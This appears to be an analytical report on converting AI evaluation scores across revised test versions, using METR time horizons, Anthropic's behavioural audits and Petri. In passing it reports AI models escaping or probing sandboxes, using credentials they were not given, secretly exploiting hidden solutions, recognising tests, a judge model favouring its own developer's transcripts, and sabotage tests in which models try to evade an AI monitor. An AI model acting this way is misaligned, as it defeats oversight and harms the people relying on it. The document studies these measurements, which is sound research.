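These are the seven published pairs on the base-2 scale:

| Model | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 2.43 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 3.09 | 1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.81 | 5.91 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.43 | 6.66 |
| o3 | 6.55 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7.11 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.17 | 8.32 |

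The old scores have a mean of 5.66 and a standard deviation of 1.96 (dividing by the number of models). The new scores have a mean of 5.60 and a standard deviation of 2.49. Least squares gives a slope of 1.26. The linear rule's slope, which is the ratio of the standard deviations, is 1.27. Both slopes are higher than the preprint's 1.206.

The difference from the preprint probably comes from changes in the scores rather than the choice of models. With the January figures, the confidence interval runs from 1.076 to 1.446 and the leave-one-out slopes range from 1.181 to 1.330. All four numbers are about 0.055 higher than in the preprint. Choosing a different set of seven models would be very unlikely to shift them so evenly, but a correction that moved all the new scores in a regular way could.

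METR's curve-fitting correction of 3 March 2026 was of this kind, and the preprint uses data retrieved in August. The correction lowers the slope because it brings the new scores of weak and strong models closer together. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives corrected METR horizons of 293.0 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, instead of 320, and 100.4 for Claude Opus 4, instead of 101. Substituting these two figures lowers the least-squares slope from 1.261 to 1.249. If the correction also added half a minute to the horizon of each GPT-4 snapshot, the slope would be 1.208, very close to the preprint's. The half-minute is a guess, but its direction matches what METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports for weak models.

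METR seems to have left the old scores uncorrected, since the same list still gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 its old-version score of 121.9 minutes. A conversion from published old scores to current new ones therefore reflects both the change of tasks and a change in curve fitting. METR could separate the two by refitting its old results without the fault.

The list also combines scores from two versions in one column. Its figure for GPT-5, 137.3 minutes, matches the old version, while its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the new one. These figures make Claude Opus 4.5's horizon 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's, compared with 1.5 times in METR's January figures, which use the new version for both models.

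### Regression and the linear rule

Least squares chooses the line that minimises the squared errors in the predicted new scores. It treats the old scores as exact, a limitation noted in the preprint. Noise in the old scores spreads them out without changing the new ones, which makes the fitted line less steep.

A regression that predicts old scores from new ones minimises errors in the old scores rather than the new ones, so it produces a different line. For the seven models, its slope is 0.78, or 1.28 when the axes are swapped back. The linear rule's slope of 1.27 lies between the two regression slopes. Because this rule only matches means and standard deviations, swapping the tests gives the reciprocal slope and the same line.

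OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes on the old scale. Regression converts this to 230 minutes on the new scale, and the reverse regression converts 230 back to 170. The linear rule converts 173 to 232 and 232 back to 173.

The choice between least squares and the linear rule makes little difference here because the correlation between old and new scores is 0.992. A behavioural audit with noisier scores could have a correlation of 0.8. With the same standard deviations, the least-squares slope would then be 1.02, while the linear rule's slope would still be 1.27. An analyst using least squares might wrongly conclude that the new version spreads the models out no more than the old one.

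### Checking the conversion against later measurements

In minutes, the linear rule fitted to the January figures is

new horizon = 0.332 × (old horizon)^1.271

The rule leaves an old horizon of 58 minutes unchanged, lowers shorter ones and raises longer ones. METR's January announcement gave no new score for several recent models. The rule converts the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 173 minutes to 232, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 149, Claude Opus 4.1 from 114 to 137, and xAI's Grok 4 from 109 to 129.

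METR has since measured two of these four on the new version. It has also published new scores for the seven rerun models missing from the announcement's table. That makes nine models that played no part in fitting the rule. Their horizons are in minutes, and METR's figures are rounded:

| Model | Old version | Converted by the rule | Measured on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6 | 3.2 | 4 |
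| GPT-4 Turbo | 7 | 3.9 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 19 | 14 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 22 | 17 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| o1 | 41 | 37 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 | 137 | 101 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 232 | 237 |

The converted scores are typically off by a little over 20% (root-mean-square error on the logarithmic scale), and the worst is 35% too high. The old scores, left unchanged, would have been off by more than 50% on the same measure. So the rule derived from the seven models is useful, at least for horizons between a few minutes and a few hours.

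The rule did worst on Claude Opus 4.1. Its horizon was a third longer than Claude Opus 4's on the old version, but both models' horizons were 101 minutes on the new one. A conversion rule preserves the order of the old scores, so it would have kept Claude Opus 4.1 ahead.

The close match for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was partly luck. METR originally estimated the model's old-version horizon at 162 minutes, which would have converted to about 214 minutes. The conversion is also less certain than a 2% error suggests, because with only seven pairs, the 95% prediction interval for this model runs from roughly 110 to 480 minutes. The intervals for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 are proportionally about as wide, and neither model has a new score yet to compare with its converted one.

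With all 14 rerun models, the slope is 1.28 under the linear rule and 1.26 under least squares, with a confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Rounding makes the lowest scores coarse, and two of the models ran in the old scaffold. Still, doubling the number of models left the slope almost unchanged and ruled out a slope of 1 more firmly.

### Extrapolating to GPT-2

GPT-2's horizon on the old scale was about two seconds, roughly 1/160 of the shortest among the seven models. The rule converts it to about 0.3 seconds, which is shorter than the shortest task in the suite, at about one second.

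GPT-2 is so far from the seven models that uncertainty in the slope has a large effect on its converted score. If the line still passes through the average of the seven models, GPT-2's two seconds convert to 1.7 seconds at one end of the preprint's interval for the slope and 0.1 seconds at the other, a factor of about 15. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same two slopes give 171 and 269 minutes, a factor of about 1.6.

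The interval also assumes that the straight line continues, which it may not. GPT-2's score depends mostly on very short tasks, and the January revision added none of these, so its real score on the new version might be close to two seconds. The two GPT-4 snapshots, which determine the lower end of the line, lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time. Below two minutes, difficulty rises steadily again, so a slope that depends on those snapshots may not hold there.

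Extrapolating upwards is risky too. The rule converts Claude Opus 4.5's old score to 446 minutes, but METR measured 320. Claude Opus 4.5 has the longest horizon of the seven, so we can't check a stronger model to see whether the line bends there or this model is an exception.

### How many common models a slope needs

The preprint's power analysis calculates how large an effect a study could reliably detect. With seven models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if the difference is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models.

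A formula for the standard error of a least-squares slope shows where these numbers come from:

SE(slope) = s/(SD(X)√N)

Here s is the scatter of the models around the line, SD(X) is the spread of their old scores, and N is the number of models. In the January data, s is 0.37 and SD(X) is 1.96, so seven models give a standard error of 0.072. With so few models, the difference must be about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.25, to have an 80% chance of being detected. With 31 models, the standard error falls to 0.034, and the difference only has to be about 2.9 standard errors, or 0.10.

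An analyst who assumes a slope of 1 when the true slope is 1.1 will give a model with eight times the average horizon a converted score about 19% too low. With only seven models, the analyst would usually miss this error, so finding no significant difference from 1 in a small set of common models is weak evidence that a constant adjustment is safe.

The standard error of the slope depends on the spread of the old scores, SD(X), as well as the number of models, N. Doubling SD(X) reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling N. The slope measures how much the new scores change as the old scores change, so it is hard to estimate from models with nearly equal old scores.

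The seven models are already widely spread, with two near the bottom of the range and five towards the top. Detecting a 10% difference would take 31 models with this spread, about 16 if half were at each end of the same range, and about 42 if they were evenly spaced. An auditor who used only strong models, spread like the five strongest here, would need about 175. Those five alone give a slope of 1.03, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.5, so most of the evidence that METR's new version spreads models out comes from the older, weaker ones.

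But a good set also needs models in the middle, because models at the two ends cannot show whether the relationship curves between them. METR's other seven reruns are mostly in the middle, and they lie on both sides of the line with no obvious bend.

The preprint's author recommends rerunning a fixed panel of open-weight models, because developers cannot retire models whose weights anyone can download. METR has old scores for at least six such models, from Alibaba's Qwen2-72B at about 2 minutes to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 58 minutes. None of the six has a published new score. New scores for them would help determine the conversion rule in the range between the GPT-4 snapshots and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

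### How the answer depends on the scale

Whether a constant is enough also depends on the scale on which the analyst fits the line. The preprint shows this with six models that took both MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with up to ten answer options instead of four. The author fitted the same scores on four scales:

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
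| Probit | 1.043 |
| Percentage correct | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of percentage correct | 1.984 |

The logit of a proportion p is log[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where raw scores can differ only slightly. The probit has a similar effect but uses the normal distribution. On these two scales, MMLU-Pro looks like a uniformly harder MMLU, so adding a constant would be a reasonable conversion. On the other two scales, MMLU-Pro spreads the models further apart.

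Suppose one model scores 80% on an old test and 50% on a new one, while a better model scores 90% and 69%. The gap between them is 10 percentage points on the old test and 19 on the new one, so the slope is 1.9. On the logarithmic scale, the slope is 2.7. But the better model's odds of a correct answer are about 2.25 times the other's on both tests, so the slope on the logit scale is about 1. The analyst can't tell from the scores alone which slope is right and has to decide which differences should count as equal. The MMLU comparison is also an imperfect example of linking, because the two tests differ in content and format as well as difficulty.

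The same problem affects time horizons. If the linear rule uses minutes instead of logarithms, its slope is 1.19 and it converts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 208 minutes instead of 232. Either figure might be acceptable. But for GPT-2, the rule in minutes gives 2.7 minutes, over 500 times the 0.3 seconds from the logarithmic rule. Logarithms suit horizons that range from seconds to hours, but equal steps on a logarithmic scale aren't equally hard. By Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

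Behavioural audits often report the share of conversations in which a model misbehaves. For well-behaved models this share is close to zero, where a change in percentage points differs most from the change in odds. A one-point rise roughly doubles the odds when the share starts at 1%, but increases them by only 6% when it starts at 20%. An auditor should therefore choose between the two scales before seeing which one gives the more convenient slope.

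### When a developer has only a few predecessors to run

A developer that revises its audit may have only three or four older models it can still run. Four models with the same scatter and spread as METR's seven would give the slope a 95% interval of about ±0.4. Three would give about ±1.4, which is too wide to be useful. A line always fits two models exactly, so two provide no estimate of its error. Scores for successive models from one developer may also be less spread out than those of METR's seven, which would widen the interval further.

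A rule based on one developer's models may also not suit another's. Among METR's 14 rerun models, the linear rule has a slope of 1.20 for the six from Anthropic and 1.36 for the eight from OpenAI. The difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. But the two rules convert GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's old score to 194 and 284 minutes, compared with a measured 237. A developer could reasonably use its own models to convert its old scores, but it would need a wider group of models to convert a competitor's.

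The developer can gain one more common model by running its newest model on both protocols. If that model behaves much better or worse than its predecessors, it widens the spread of scores and so improves the slope estimate more than a model near the average would. Running the old protocol requires its scenarios, investigator model and judge model, so the developer should keep them usable when it introduces the revision.

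Even with few common models, a constant adjustment may be good enough for a retired model near their average. On METR's scale, assuming a slope of 1 when the true slope is 1.27 gives an error of at most about 20% for a model within a factor of two of the average. If the retired model is far outside the range of the common models, a handful of them is too few to convert its score precisely, and the developer would do better to publish the old score with its version label.

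## Anthropic's retesting of earlier Claude models in each system card

A developer that can still run its old models can put them through the new audit, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to do this routinely. It publishes a long report called a system card with each major release, and each card compares the new model with some of its predecessors on an automated behavioural audit, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. METR's rerun followed a single large revision, whereas Anthropic revises its audit every few months, and sometimes within weeks.

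### How one audit session works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the audit in detail. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted organisations have direct access to Mythos.

A session starts with a description of the scenario the investigator model should set up. The list has about 2,100 descriptions, most of them handwritten. Some call for attempts at misuse, and some give the target model a chance to misbehave without being asked. Others cover routine use or odd situations that might bring out surprising behavior.

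The investigator then writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation), plays the user and introduces tools. It can change how much the target thinks before answering and write earlier turns as the target. If a conversation is unproductive, the investigator can rewind it and try something else. One session may contain dozens of conversations, each appearing separate to the target.

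In some sessions the tools are simulated, so if the target asks for a list of files, the investigator makes up a plausible one. In other sessions the tools are real and connect to an isolated computer, called a sandbox, which the target operates through either a graphical desktop or a scaffold such as Claude Code. Anthropic sometimes puts copies of its own code in the sandbox or starts the session from a real session between its staff and Claude.

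Finally, the judge model reads the transcript and scores the target out of 10 on several dozen dimensions, such as fraud, flattery, reckless use of tools and warmth. Anthropic runs most scenarios twice, with a different investigator each time, for a total of about 4,100 sessions per model. A chart comparing four models uses data from more than 16,000 sessions.

Two models given the same scenario description can end up in quite different conversations, because the investigator reacts to what each one writes. Running thousands of sessions averages out chance differences but not systematic ones. For example, hesitant models get a harder test if the investigator pushes harder whenever a target hesitates.

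### How the audit has changed

Anthropic has published a broad alignment assessment with its main releases since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview used about 1,150 scenarios, 2,300 sessions and roughly 30 dimensions, according to the summary in *Automated Behavioral Audit*. The audit of Opus 4.8, which came out in late May, reportedly used about 1,300 scenarios and 2,600 sessions. By September, both numbers had grown by more than half.

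Anthropic also changed the audit's content, adding scenarios and three new metrics about escaping from sandboxes and related behaviour in the September card. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5, and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new model's audit had roughly 2,000 scenarios. That is close to the earlier number, but Anthropic had meanwhile broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. A similar number of scenarios therefore doesn't show that two audits are the same.

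In September, the investigators were Mythos 5 and a variant trained only to be helpful, without the usual safeguards. Mythos 5 was also the judge. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so the April audit almost certainly used other models in these roles.

Another of Anthropic's tests suggests how much a new judge could change the scores. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts of bad behaviour, telling them that some came from Claude and others from a competitor's model. Mythos 5.1 graded the supposed Claude transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently, the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind. If Mythos 5.1 replaced Mythos 5 as the audit's judge and recognised the transcripts as Claude's, every Claude model might appear 0.1 points better behaved than before. This would hardly affect comparisons within the new card, since all the Claude models would benefit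 about equally, but a comparison with the previous card would show a false improvement.

If only the judge changes, a developer that has kept the old models' transcripts can have the new judge score them without running the models again. This works even for a model that nobody can run any more, much as METR could correct its curve fitting for retired models. New scenarios or a new investigator would require new conversations, and so access to the old model.

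### Why one score means little on its own

The judge scores almost every transcript on every dimension, whatever its topic. For example, a conversation about personal finance gets scores for harmful sexual content and political propaganda. The judge skips a dimension only when it can't apply, such as how a model reacts to words written on its behalf when the investigator wrote none. Anthropic concludes that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios.

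Suppose that 100 of the 2,100 scenarios invite fraud, and that the judge gives 1 to any transcript without fraud. A model that averages 4 on the fraud scenarios and 1 on the rest gets an overall fraud score of 1.14. If Anthropic swaps 100 of the other scenarios for fraud scenarios, the same model gets 1.29. Its score is now twice as far above the minimum, although its behaviour hasn't changed. A better model that averages 2 on the fraud scenarios would go from 1.05 to 1.10, so it would have the lower score on both versions.

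Broad dimensions can behave worse than this. Anthropic's headline measure, misaligned behaviour, combines cooperation with malicious users and harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Here are invented scores for two models:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse scenarios | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Own-initiative scenarios | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Overall, with 70% misuse scenarios | 2.52 | 2.06 |
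| Overall, with 30% misuse scenarios | 1.88 | 2.14 |

Changing the mix of scenarios reverses the two models' ranking. A conversion rule can't reproduce this because it always keeps the old ranking. The developer has to run both models on the new mix, or at least go back to the separate scores for each type of scenario.

The real models differ in similar ways. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, on the headline measure. It cooperated with misuse a little more and was slightly more likely to get around steps that require human approval. But it was less likely to ignore explicit constraints, and it probed the limits of its sandbox slightly less. With a different mix of scenarios, the small difference on the headline measure might disappear or reverse.

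Anthropic's review of its training data contains a more extreme case. A classifier screened training episodes for models that used or looked for credentials they shouldn't have. In a fixed set of environments used in training since the earliest models in the comparison, it flagged fewer than 0.01% of each model's episodes, and none of Mythos 5.1's. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training environments, including newer ones, it flagged 0.43% of episodes. A reader who compared that 0.43% with an older model's rate in the fixed set would think Mythos 5.1 was more than 40 times as prone to this behavior.

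Retesting older models also helps readers interpret a low score. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.1 did so in 21% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39%. On its own, the 3.1% figure could reflect either good behavior or a sandbox with few ways out, but the earlier models' results rule out the second explanation.

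### What Anthropic discloses about its reruns

Indirect but fairly strong evidence suggests that Anthropic reran the older models for the September audit, though its description of the audit doesn't say so outright. Anthropic conducts about 4,100 sessions "for each model", and the captions repeat this number for every model in the charts. It also gives results for Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 on the newly added sandbox metrics, which could not have come from a version of the audit without the sandbox scenarios.

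Some of these scores may have come from the July audit of Opus 5, if that audit already included the same scenarios. Reusing them would be harmless as long as the investigators and the judge were also the same. Anthropic says it used Mythos 5 as the judge while evaluating Mythos 5.1, but it's not entirely clear whether Mythos 5 also judged the comparison models. If it judged all of them, it scored its own transcripts.

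Anthropic is more explicit about several other tests in the same card. To compare how often models mention a hidden grader, it took "fresh Opus 5 samples" on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 had done in training and had the same model judge both models' outputs. It also states that one judge model graded everything for its measures of cheating during training.

The clearest example is a pair of sabotage tests, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena. In both, the model being tested has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making an AI monitor suspicious. Anthropic replaced the monitor with Opus 4.8 and added an automated search for system prompts that make sabotage harder to notice. It then tested every model with every prompt and reported each model's highest success rate.

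The new prompts affected models differently. In LinuxArena, they raised Mythos 5.1's success rate the most and Opus 4.8's much less, while Sonnet 5's stayed near zero with every prompt. A conversion from old to new scores based on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 would have greatly underestimated Mythos 5.1's new score.

In an outside partner's test of Fable 5.1, the older and newer models didn't all run in the same version of the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the sandbox to read files it shouldn't have had access to. The partner searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Opus 5 ran only after the partner had fixed the flaw, so Anthropic draws no conclusion about what Opus 5 would have done. The partner could find out by testing Opus 5 in the flawed sandbox, which is a good reason to keep old test environments with their faults intact.

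Another difficulty is that scenarios taken from real incidents can bias the comparison against older models. In some of the audit's scenarios, the investigator continues a real session in which a Claude model, presumably an older one, did something destructive or reckless. If Anthropic picks scenarios because Mythos 5 behaved badly in them, Mythos 5 will tend to score badly, and a successor with the same overall tendencies will look better because the scenarios weren't chosen from its own failures. Anthropic uses such sessions sparingly, partly because a transcript that one model wrote is unnatural for another to continue. It could check for this bias by scoring the models with and without those scenarios.

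### Chains of overlapping comparisons

Each card includes only a few earlier models, so readers can compare two models that never appear together only through other models tested alongside both. In the April 2026 card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared it with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, according to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8's. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures. On 1 September, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Later that month, Opus 5.5 did better than all of them.

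For November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results for four models from the Mythos 5.2 card. These results cover one property of the models' audit transcripts, not their overall behaviour. The table lists the models Anthropic names in these comparisons, but omits April and the Opus 5.5 release.

| Model | June | July | 1 September | November |
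|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | yes | yes | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | new | yes | yes | – |
| Sonnet 5 | – | yes | yes | – |
| Opus 5 | – | new | yes | yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | new | yes |
| Opus 5.5 | – | – | – | yes |
| Mythos 5.2 | – | – | – | new |

Where the comparisons overlap, they agree. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 in both July and September. Mythos 5.1 tried to leave its sandbox less often than Mythos 5 in September, and again in November's test of more than 1,800 scenarios. This agreement supports the order of the models, but not the size of the differences between them.

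Even the order of the models becomes uncertain when differences are small. In June, Mythos 5 was about as well behaved as Opus 4.8, and in September, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5. These results don't establish that Mythos 5.1 is better behaved than Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 could have a small advantage over Mythos 5, and that advantage might be as large as Mythos 5.1's improvement. Testing Mythos 5.1 and Opus 4.8 on the same version of the audit would show which is better behaved.

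Errors build up when a chain has to carry numbers as well as an order. Suppose that each revision changes every model's score by a somewhat different amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between models, and that neighbouring cards share three models. With thousands of sessions per model, the noise from individual sessions is small enough to ignore. The standard error of the estimated average change is then 0.3/√3, or 0.17. If the errors of different links are independent, their variances add, so a chain of k links has a standard error of

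0.17 × √k

Four links give 0.35. If the developer instead runs the oldest model on the newest audit, with 4,100 sessions for each model and a standard deviation of 1.5 between sessions, the difference between the oldest and newest models' scores has a standard error of about 0.03.

Bias builds up faster when it is in the same direction at every link. If each link is off by 0.05, four links are off by 0.2. Such a bias could arise because the shared models are usually the most recent ones, and they may react to each revision differently from older models, for instance because Anthropic had already trained them to avoid the failures that prompted the revision.

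Differences in spread multiply, so if each revision stretches the gaps between models by 10%, four revisions stretch them by 46%. An analyst checking one link at a time would have little chance of noticing a 10% stretch, since detecting a difference of that size took about 31 common models in the analysis of METR's scores. The July and September comparisons have three models in common, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

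A reader can limit these errors by linking models in as few steps as possible. Opus 5 appears in both the July and November cards, so it connects Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5.2 in two steps, although the November figures cover only one property. Anthropic could reduce the errors further by keeping the same one or two old models in every card, so that any two cards would share them, however many revisions lay between. Each revision would require another 4,100 sessions for every model kept.

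### Settings that differ between generations

Two generations of models may not accept the same inputs, such as prefill, even on the same version of the audit. In a full-turn prefill, the tester writes a complete earlier reply in the target's voice, perhaps one in which it agreed to something harmful, and sees how the model continues. In a partial-turn prefill, the tester writes only the start of the next reply and the model has to finish it. Anthropic calls partial-turn prefill the more powerful technique and says it is not generally available to outside users for Opus 4.6 or any newer Claude model. Anthropic's investigators can also prefill a model's private reasoning, which commercial users cannot do.

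An outside auditor whose old protocol relied on partial-turn prefill could therefore use that protocol on Opus 4.5 but not on Opus 4.6. Dropping prefill for Opus 4.6 alone would make it look safer, because it would face a weaker attack. A fair comparison requires dropping prefill for both models and rerunning Opus 4.5.

Full-turn prefill may also become harder to use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Opus 5.5 came with a safeguard called preserved thinking, which stops customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation, to prevent competitors from copying the model's abilities. It applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so whether an auditor can run a given script might depend on when they signed up.

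Starting with Opus 4.8, newer models reportedly let developers add system messages in the middle of a conversation as well as at the start. Testers can then easily check what a model does when the company deploying it changes its instructions halfway through. With an older model, the tester would have to put the new instructions in a user's message, which models are generally supposed to give less weight. A difference in behaviour between the older and newer models could then come from the type of message.

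Thinking settings are harder to match. Many Claude models can answer either directly or after private reasoning. Opus 5.5 always reasons first, though developers can adjust how much, and Mythos 5 couldn't run with thinking off in LinuxArena. Mythos 5.1 completed its sabotage unnoticed in about 22% of attempts with thinking off and 13% with it on. If one model ran with thinking off and another with it on, a gap of nine percentage points could therefore come from the setting alone. METR found that scaffolds can have the same kind of uneven effect on capability scores.

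Matching the settings exactly isn't always best. If most people used an older model with thinking off and use its successor with thinking on, testing both with thinking on shows how the models differ, but not how users' experience has changed. An auditor with enough money could test the older model in both modes, which would separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the new weights, at least for the older model.

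System prompts involve a similar choice. People who use Claude through claude.ai, Anthropic's website and app, get a model with a long default prompt, while developers who connect their software directly write their own. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models when Anthropic tested it without the claude.ai prompt. The prompt's safety instructions improved its handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. In June, Anthropic had also found weaknesses in Mythos 5, including some in child safety, and had largely dealt with them by updating the claude.ai prompt.

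If an auditor tests an older model without a system prompt and its successor through claude.ai, the successor may look better even if its weights are worse. The auditor should give both models the same prompt to compare weights, or give each model the prompt it had in use to compare products, which requires a dated copy of each prompt. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, the investigator writes a prompt for each scenario, so the claude.ai prompt isn't normally used.

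### Products that pass requests to another model

Some products don't always answer with the model they are named after. When Fable 5.1's safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 does if it is about biology or AI research. Mythos 5.1 has no replacement model, so a block ends the conversation.

To measure the effect, Anthropic ran a smaller version of the audit, with about 720 scenarios using simulated tools, on Fable 5.1 with all its safeguards and replacements switched on. Scores on several dimensions became slightly worse, which Anthropic attributes to cases where the replacement is less well aligned than Fable 5.1. Such a replacement is also less capable, so its help is probably less useful to a malicious user. The audit doesn't capture this well because, according to Anthropic, the misuse dimensions at such low scores mostly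 reflect a model's willingness to give slight help rather than how dangerous that help is.

Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still answer some requests in place of Fable 5.2. An outside auditor who runs cybersecurity scenarios on Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.8 to measure progress may therefore partly be comparing Opus 4.8 with itself. The auditor would need a record of which model wrote each reply.

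Changes to the safeguards can also move a product's score while its models stay the same. In a hypothetical example, a model would score 1.4 by itself, its replacement would score 2.0, and the replacement takes over in 20% of sessions, so the product scores 1.52. If the developer makes its filters more precise and cuts takeovers by 55%, the score falls to 1.45. A reduction of that size is realistic, since Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing.

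Retesting a legacy product is therefore more complicated than retesting a legacy model, because the filters around the weights and the replacement model can change even if the weights are fixed. When a developer retires a replacement model, any product that depends on it has to change too.

### Newer models recognise the audit more often

Two models given the same scenarios may differ in how often they treat them as tests. For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for evaluation awareness in the audit transcripts. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

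If models behave better when they think they are being tested, the comparison favours the newer ones. Suppose that awareness lowers the misbehaviour score by half a point in the transcripts it affects. The 11-percentage-point difference in awareness between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 would then make Mythos 5.2 look about 0.06 points better than it should. This bias is small, but the differences between successive models may also be small.

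The effect could go the other way. In a similar analysis of Mythos 5.1, mostly on an early snapshot, Anthropic found cases where the model believed the situation was a fake set up to test it and still went ahead with a harmful request or an unauthorised action. It also found cases where the model suspected a test and behaved well. Neither kind of case shows whether the belief changed what the model did. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Until Anthropic publishes one, readers can't correct the comparison between generations for test awareness.

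### When an older model can't do the wrong thing

A model can score well on an audit because it lacks the skill to misbehave. As Anthropic adds scenarios with real tools, its older models have to work in scaffolds that may not have existed when it trained them. A model that can't navigate a sandbox won't escape from it, and its low misbehaviour score would make newer, more competent models look worse by comparison.

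Anthropic had a version of this problem when preparing training environments in which models operate a computer through its screen. Staff checked the environments for loopholes with older models, which weren't capable enough to find some of them, and Mythos 5.1 found more. When Anthropic later examined every environment, about half rewarded cheating or had accessible loopholes. It has since found that weaker models discover more of these loopholes when given much more computing time and specially designed scaffolds and prompts. An older model's clean record may therefore depend on how much effort the tester put in.

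Ability matters less when misbehaving is easy, as it was when Anthropic gave models computer tasks that began with a login screen but didn't give them a password. Every Claude model in production tried to obtain or guess credentials in every run. This result shows that the older models weren't holding back from misconduct they were able to attempt, but it doesn't help link two tests, because a scenario on which all models get the same score can't show how they differ.

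One remedy is to look separately at the cases in which a model had the opportunity. In another of Anthropic's tests, models receive a coding problem whose solution is hidden in the files, and Anthropic records whether they use it without telling the user. It reports this rate both for all tasks and for only those in which the model found the solution. The two rates can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose an older model finds the solution in 20% of tasks and secretly uses it in 80% of those, while a newer model finds it in 80% and secretly uses it in 40% of those. The newer model has the higher rate over all tasks, 32% against 16%, but the older model's rate is twice as high among tasks in which the model found the solution.

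The second comparison is also imperfect, because the older model probably finds only the solutions that are easiest to spot, and models may be more or less open about those than about well-hidden ones. Comparing the models only on tasks where both found the solution would remove most of this difference but shrink the sample.

Counting attempts as well as successes also makes the score less dependent on a model's ability. During the September audit, Mythos 5.1 tried to escape its sandbox in some of the impossible tasks and failed each time. Anthropic scores the attempts, whereas a measure of successful escapes would have given the model a perfect score. Ability still affects the score, because a model has to notice a possible way out before it can try it.

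An older model can also look worse than it is because it makes mistakes. A model that misreads a tool's output may delete the wrong files or report that a failed task succeeded, and the judge could score either as misconduct. An auditor can check for both kinds of error by giving each model harmless tasks in the same sandbox and scaffold. If an older model fails most of them, its behaviour scores in that setting are weak evidence of its intentions, and the scenarios with simulated conversations and simpler tools are a better basis for comparing it with its successors.

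## Petri 2.0: the same models tested before and after the scenarios were rewritten

Outsiders can't run Anthropic's internal audit, but anyone can run Petri, an open-source tool that works in much the same way. The user supplies scenario descriptions and chooses one model as investigator and another as judge. Petri works with models from many developers, and outside researchers have used it on several generations of Claude (covered in a later section). When Anthropic revised Petri in January 2026, it ran ten models on both the old and the rewritten scenarios, which is a single-group experiment on a behavioural audit.

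### Three versions and their common models

Anthropic's *Petri* (October 2025) introduced the tool with 111 scenarios and results for 14 models. Each of five models served as both investigator and judge, in all 25 pairings. The judges scored 36 dimensions of behaviour from 1 to 10, and Petri rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1.

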